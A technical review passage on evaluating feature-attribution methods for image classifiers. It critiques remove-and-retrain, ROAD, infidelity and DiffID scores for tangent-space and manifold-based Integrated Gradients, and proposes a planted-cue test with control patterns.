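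Song, Cha and Seo (2023) proved in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an attribution's retraining score can improve even when the attribution loses all information about the model. Their example has two independent random bits, and the label equals the first. One attribution method points to whichever bit the model is supposed to use, which is sometimes the second. Editing its output to always point to the first bit improves the score, because removing that bit always destroys the information about the label.

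The test also favours attributions that form solid patches. On photographs of birds, Song and colleagues removed half the pixels without using any attribution. Retrained networks were right 71 per cent of the time when the missing pixels were scattered, but 28 per cent when they formed a single rectangle. Blurring attribution maps improved their retraining scores in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the network. Blurring also improved scores in 78 of 81 comparisons on ROAD, a variant designed to reduce such problems.

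Projection could benefit in the same way. An autoencoder's tangent vectors tend to be smooth images, so a projected map might score better simply because its highest-ranked pixels are close together. However, *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can use the positions of missing pixels as clues, which would raise its accuracy and make the attribution look worse.

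### A pixel ranking that ignores the classifier

On MNIST32, Bordt and colleagues tested a ranking that made no use of the classifier. For each pixel i, let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else. They scored the pixel by

‖Peᵢ‖

which is the tangential fraction of eᵢ. The score is high for pixels that change when the digit changes shape, and zero for pixels that are always black. At remove-and-retrain, this ranking beat the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient. Input × Gradient, which had the highest average tangential fraction of the four, came second.

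Bordt and colleagues concluded that the tangent space provides a notion of feature importance. It does so for the data, but the feature ranking would be the same whether the classifier was accurate, untrained or trained on random labels. This ranking still did best at remove-and-retrain, which shows that a method can do so without providing any information about the network.

This is probably because MNIST32 images contain only a digit, so the pixels that vary are mostly those that distinguish one digit from another. The same decoder generated the images and supplied the tangent space, so the ranking could not miss a faint signal that the decoder had failed to reproduce. Smooth tangent patterns may also have helped by producing solid patches.

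The ranking would fail if the images also contained irrelevant objects that varied. The squared scores of all the pixels add up to k, the dimension of the manifold:

Σᵢ ‖Peᵢ‖² = k

Suppose each image has a digit that varies in 10 ways and, on separate pixels, an irrelevant object that varies independently in 30 ways. The digit's pixels then share a total of 10, and the object's pixels share a total of 30. If both cover the same number of pixels, the ranking would tend to remove the object first and leave the digit readable.

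Bordt and colleagues give BlockMNIST as an example of this failure, but the ranking fails only if the irrelevant object varies. If the square in BlockMNIST looks the same in every image, small movements along the manifold don't change it, so its pixels score zero.

Results on larger photographs also weaken the link between tangent attributions and good retraining scores. SmoothGrad had a higher tangential fraction than the plain gradient on all six of Bordt and colleagues' datasets, but Hooker and colleagues found that it did worse on remove-and-retrain than a single estimate. The methods that clearly beat a random ranking either squared the noisy estimates before averaging them or used their variance, and neither operation moves an attribution towards the tangent space.

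### Randomising the network

The tangent-space ranking would fail the parameter-randomisation test, because it does not depend on the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this test in 2018, along with another that trains the network on shuffled labels and checks whether the attributions change. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients pass both. Guided backpropagation, which changes how gradients flow backwards through the network, fails both.

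Passing the test shows that an attribution depends on the weights, but not that it describes their effect correctly. The test also favours unprojected gradients, because projected maps are built from the same few patterns, so they look more stable when the weights change.

### The evidence for manifold-based paths

The methods that change the path of Integrated Gradients to follow a learned manifold also rely on these indirect tests. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* bases its claim of faithfulness on a measure called infidelity:

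average of (ξ·A − [f(x) − f(x − ξ)])²

Here A is the attribution and ξ is a change to the input, such as the difference between the image and a noisy baseline. On the pet photographs, the manifold method scored 1.86 and ordinary Integrated Gradients scored 7.65, where lower is better.

The formula suits a gradient, because multiplying a gradient by a change in the input predicts the effect on the output. Integrated Gradients already includes that multiplication. For f = 2x with input 3 and baseline 0, it correctly gives 6, the full change in output, but the formula multiplies this by 3 again and predicts 18. Unless the researchers first rescaled the attributions, part of the advantage could come from the size of the scores. The paper's other measures, maximum sensitivity and similarity under attack, concern stability, so a map that never changed would score perfectly on both.

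Kim and colleagues base their claim for the manifold-aligned guided path on DiffID, which they say cancels errors caused by unnatural images. Their formal definition of DiffID would always give zero, because it subtracts the outputs for two identical images, one that keeps only the highest-ranked pixels and one that removes only the lowest-ranked ones. Their reported scores instead equal the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, with pixels replaced by the average colour.

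This subtraction does not generally cancel the effect of unnatural inputs. In the three-input example with zeros as replacements, the full gradient's insertion area is 9.5 and the projected gradient's is 8.5. The full gradient also leads by 1 on deletion, so its lead after subtraction is 2.

The guided path's good results are still some evidence in its favor, because DiffID runs the classifier on patchy images and so doesn't automatically favor a path through realistic ones. But the guided path's advantage over ordinary guidance came from insertion. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.343 on insertion, compared with 0.321 for ordinary guidance. On deletion, where lower is better, it did slightly worse, at 0.076 compared with 0.068.

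A realistic path also does not seem necessary for a high score. Kim and colleagues' spectral path paper tested Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. With ResNet18 on the pet photographs, Blur Integrated Gradients scored 0.546 on DiffID and the spectral path scored 0.521. Neither method uses a learned manifold, but both scored higher than the manifold-aligned guided path, which scored 0.464 in the other paper. Plain Integrated Gradients had the same score in both papers, which suggests that the figures are comparable.

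The spectral paper also retested Manifold Integrated Gradients, which scored below plain Integrated Gradients in seven of nine comparisons and was at most 0.0024 ahead in the other two. This adds to the evidence against a benefit from realistic paths alone, but it is not an independent replication, since several researchers worked on both papers. The spectral path did best at remove-and-retrain on CIFAR10 and at ROAD on ImageNet. It introduces an image's main structures before its details, so part of that success might come from both tests giving better scores to solid patches.

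Which method scores best can even depend on how a test uses the attribution scores. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* found that Blur Integrated Gradients did best when insertion and deletion ranked pixels by the magnitude of their scores, while the paper's own method gained most when the test also used their signs. Infidelity and insertion results therefore give some support to claims that manifold-based paths are faithful, but they do not establish that following the manifold makes an attribution more faithful.

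### A planted cue in a fixed model

In a fairer test, researchers would plant a cue of known size and direction in the training images and leave the network unchanged after training. For example, they could brighten 400 scattered pixels by 0.02 in 90 per cent of the training images of one class and 10 per cent of the images of every other class. They would train the network on these images, not on autoencoder reconstructions.

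Researchers could then measure the network's reliance on the cue by adding it to test images and removing it. Both versions of an image would be realistic, because images with and without the cue occur in every class. This measurement needs no replacement colour, generative model or retraining, so it avoids the main biases of the other tests.

Suppose adding the cue p raises the score by 2, and the network is roughly linear over such a small change. The full gradient then predicts the effect correctly, with ∇f·p ≈ 2. The projected gradient predicts

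P∇f·p = ∇f·Pp

If the estimated tangent space captures only 1 per cent of the cue's squared length, and the rest of the gradient has no component along Pp, this prediction is 0.02, which leaves out 99 per cent of a response that the network demonstrably learned.

Researchers could repeat the test with stronger and weaker cues, some in directions that the autoencoder reproduces well and others in directions that it loses. If projection removes only noise, the projected gradient should still predict the effect of every cue the network uses. If critics are right, it should fail to predict the effect of cues that the network has learned but the autoencoder loses.

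*Local Additive Feature Attribution* already describes part of this design, a test for text classifiers in which researchers insert known shortcut words, verify that the classifier uses them, and check whether attributions rank them near the top. The verification step matters for images too. Kim and colleagues found that their guided path highlighted watermarks that often appeared with certain flowers, and took this as evidence that the path faithfully reveals spurious correlations. Confirming this would require adding and removing the watermarks to see whether the predictions changed.

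The planted-cue test would also need two control patterns. The first would appear equally often in every class and be unrelated to the other features, so it would not help the network predict the class. If adding this pattern barely changed the output, an attribution that assigned it a large effect would be wrong.

The other control would never appear during training, like the date that a new X-ray machine prints in the corner of its images. The full gradient would include any response to this control left over from the model's starting weights, and exact projection onto the tangent space would remove it, so researchers should score this control separately.
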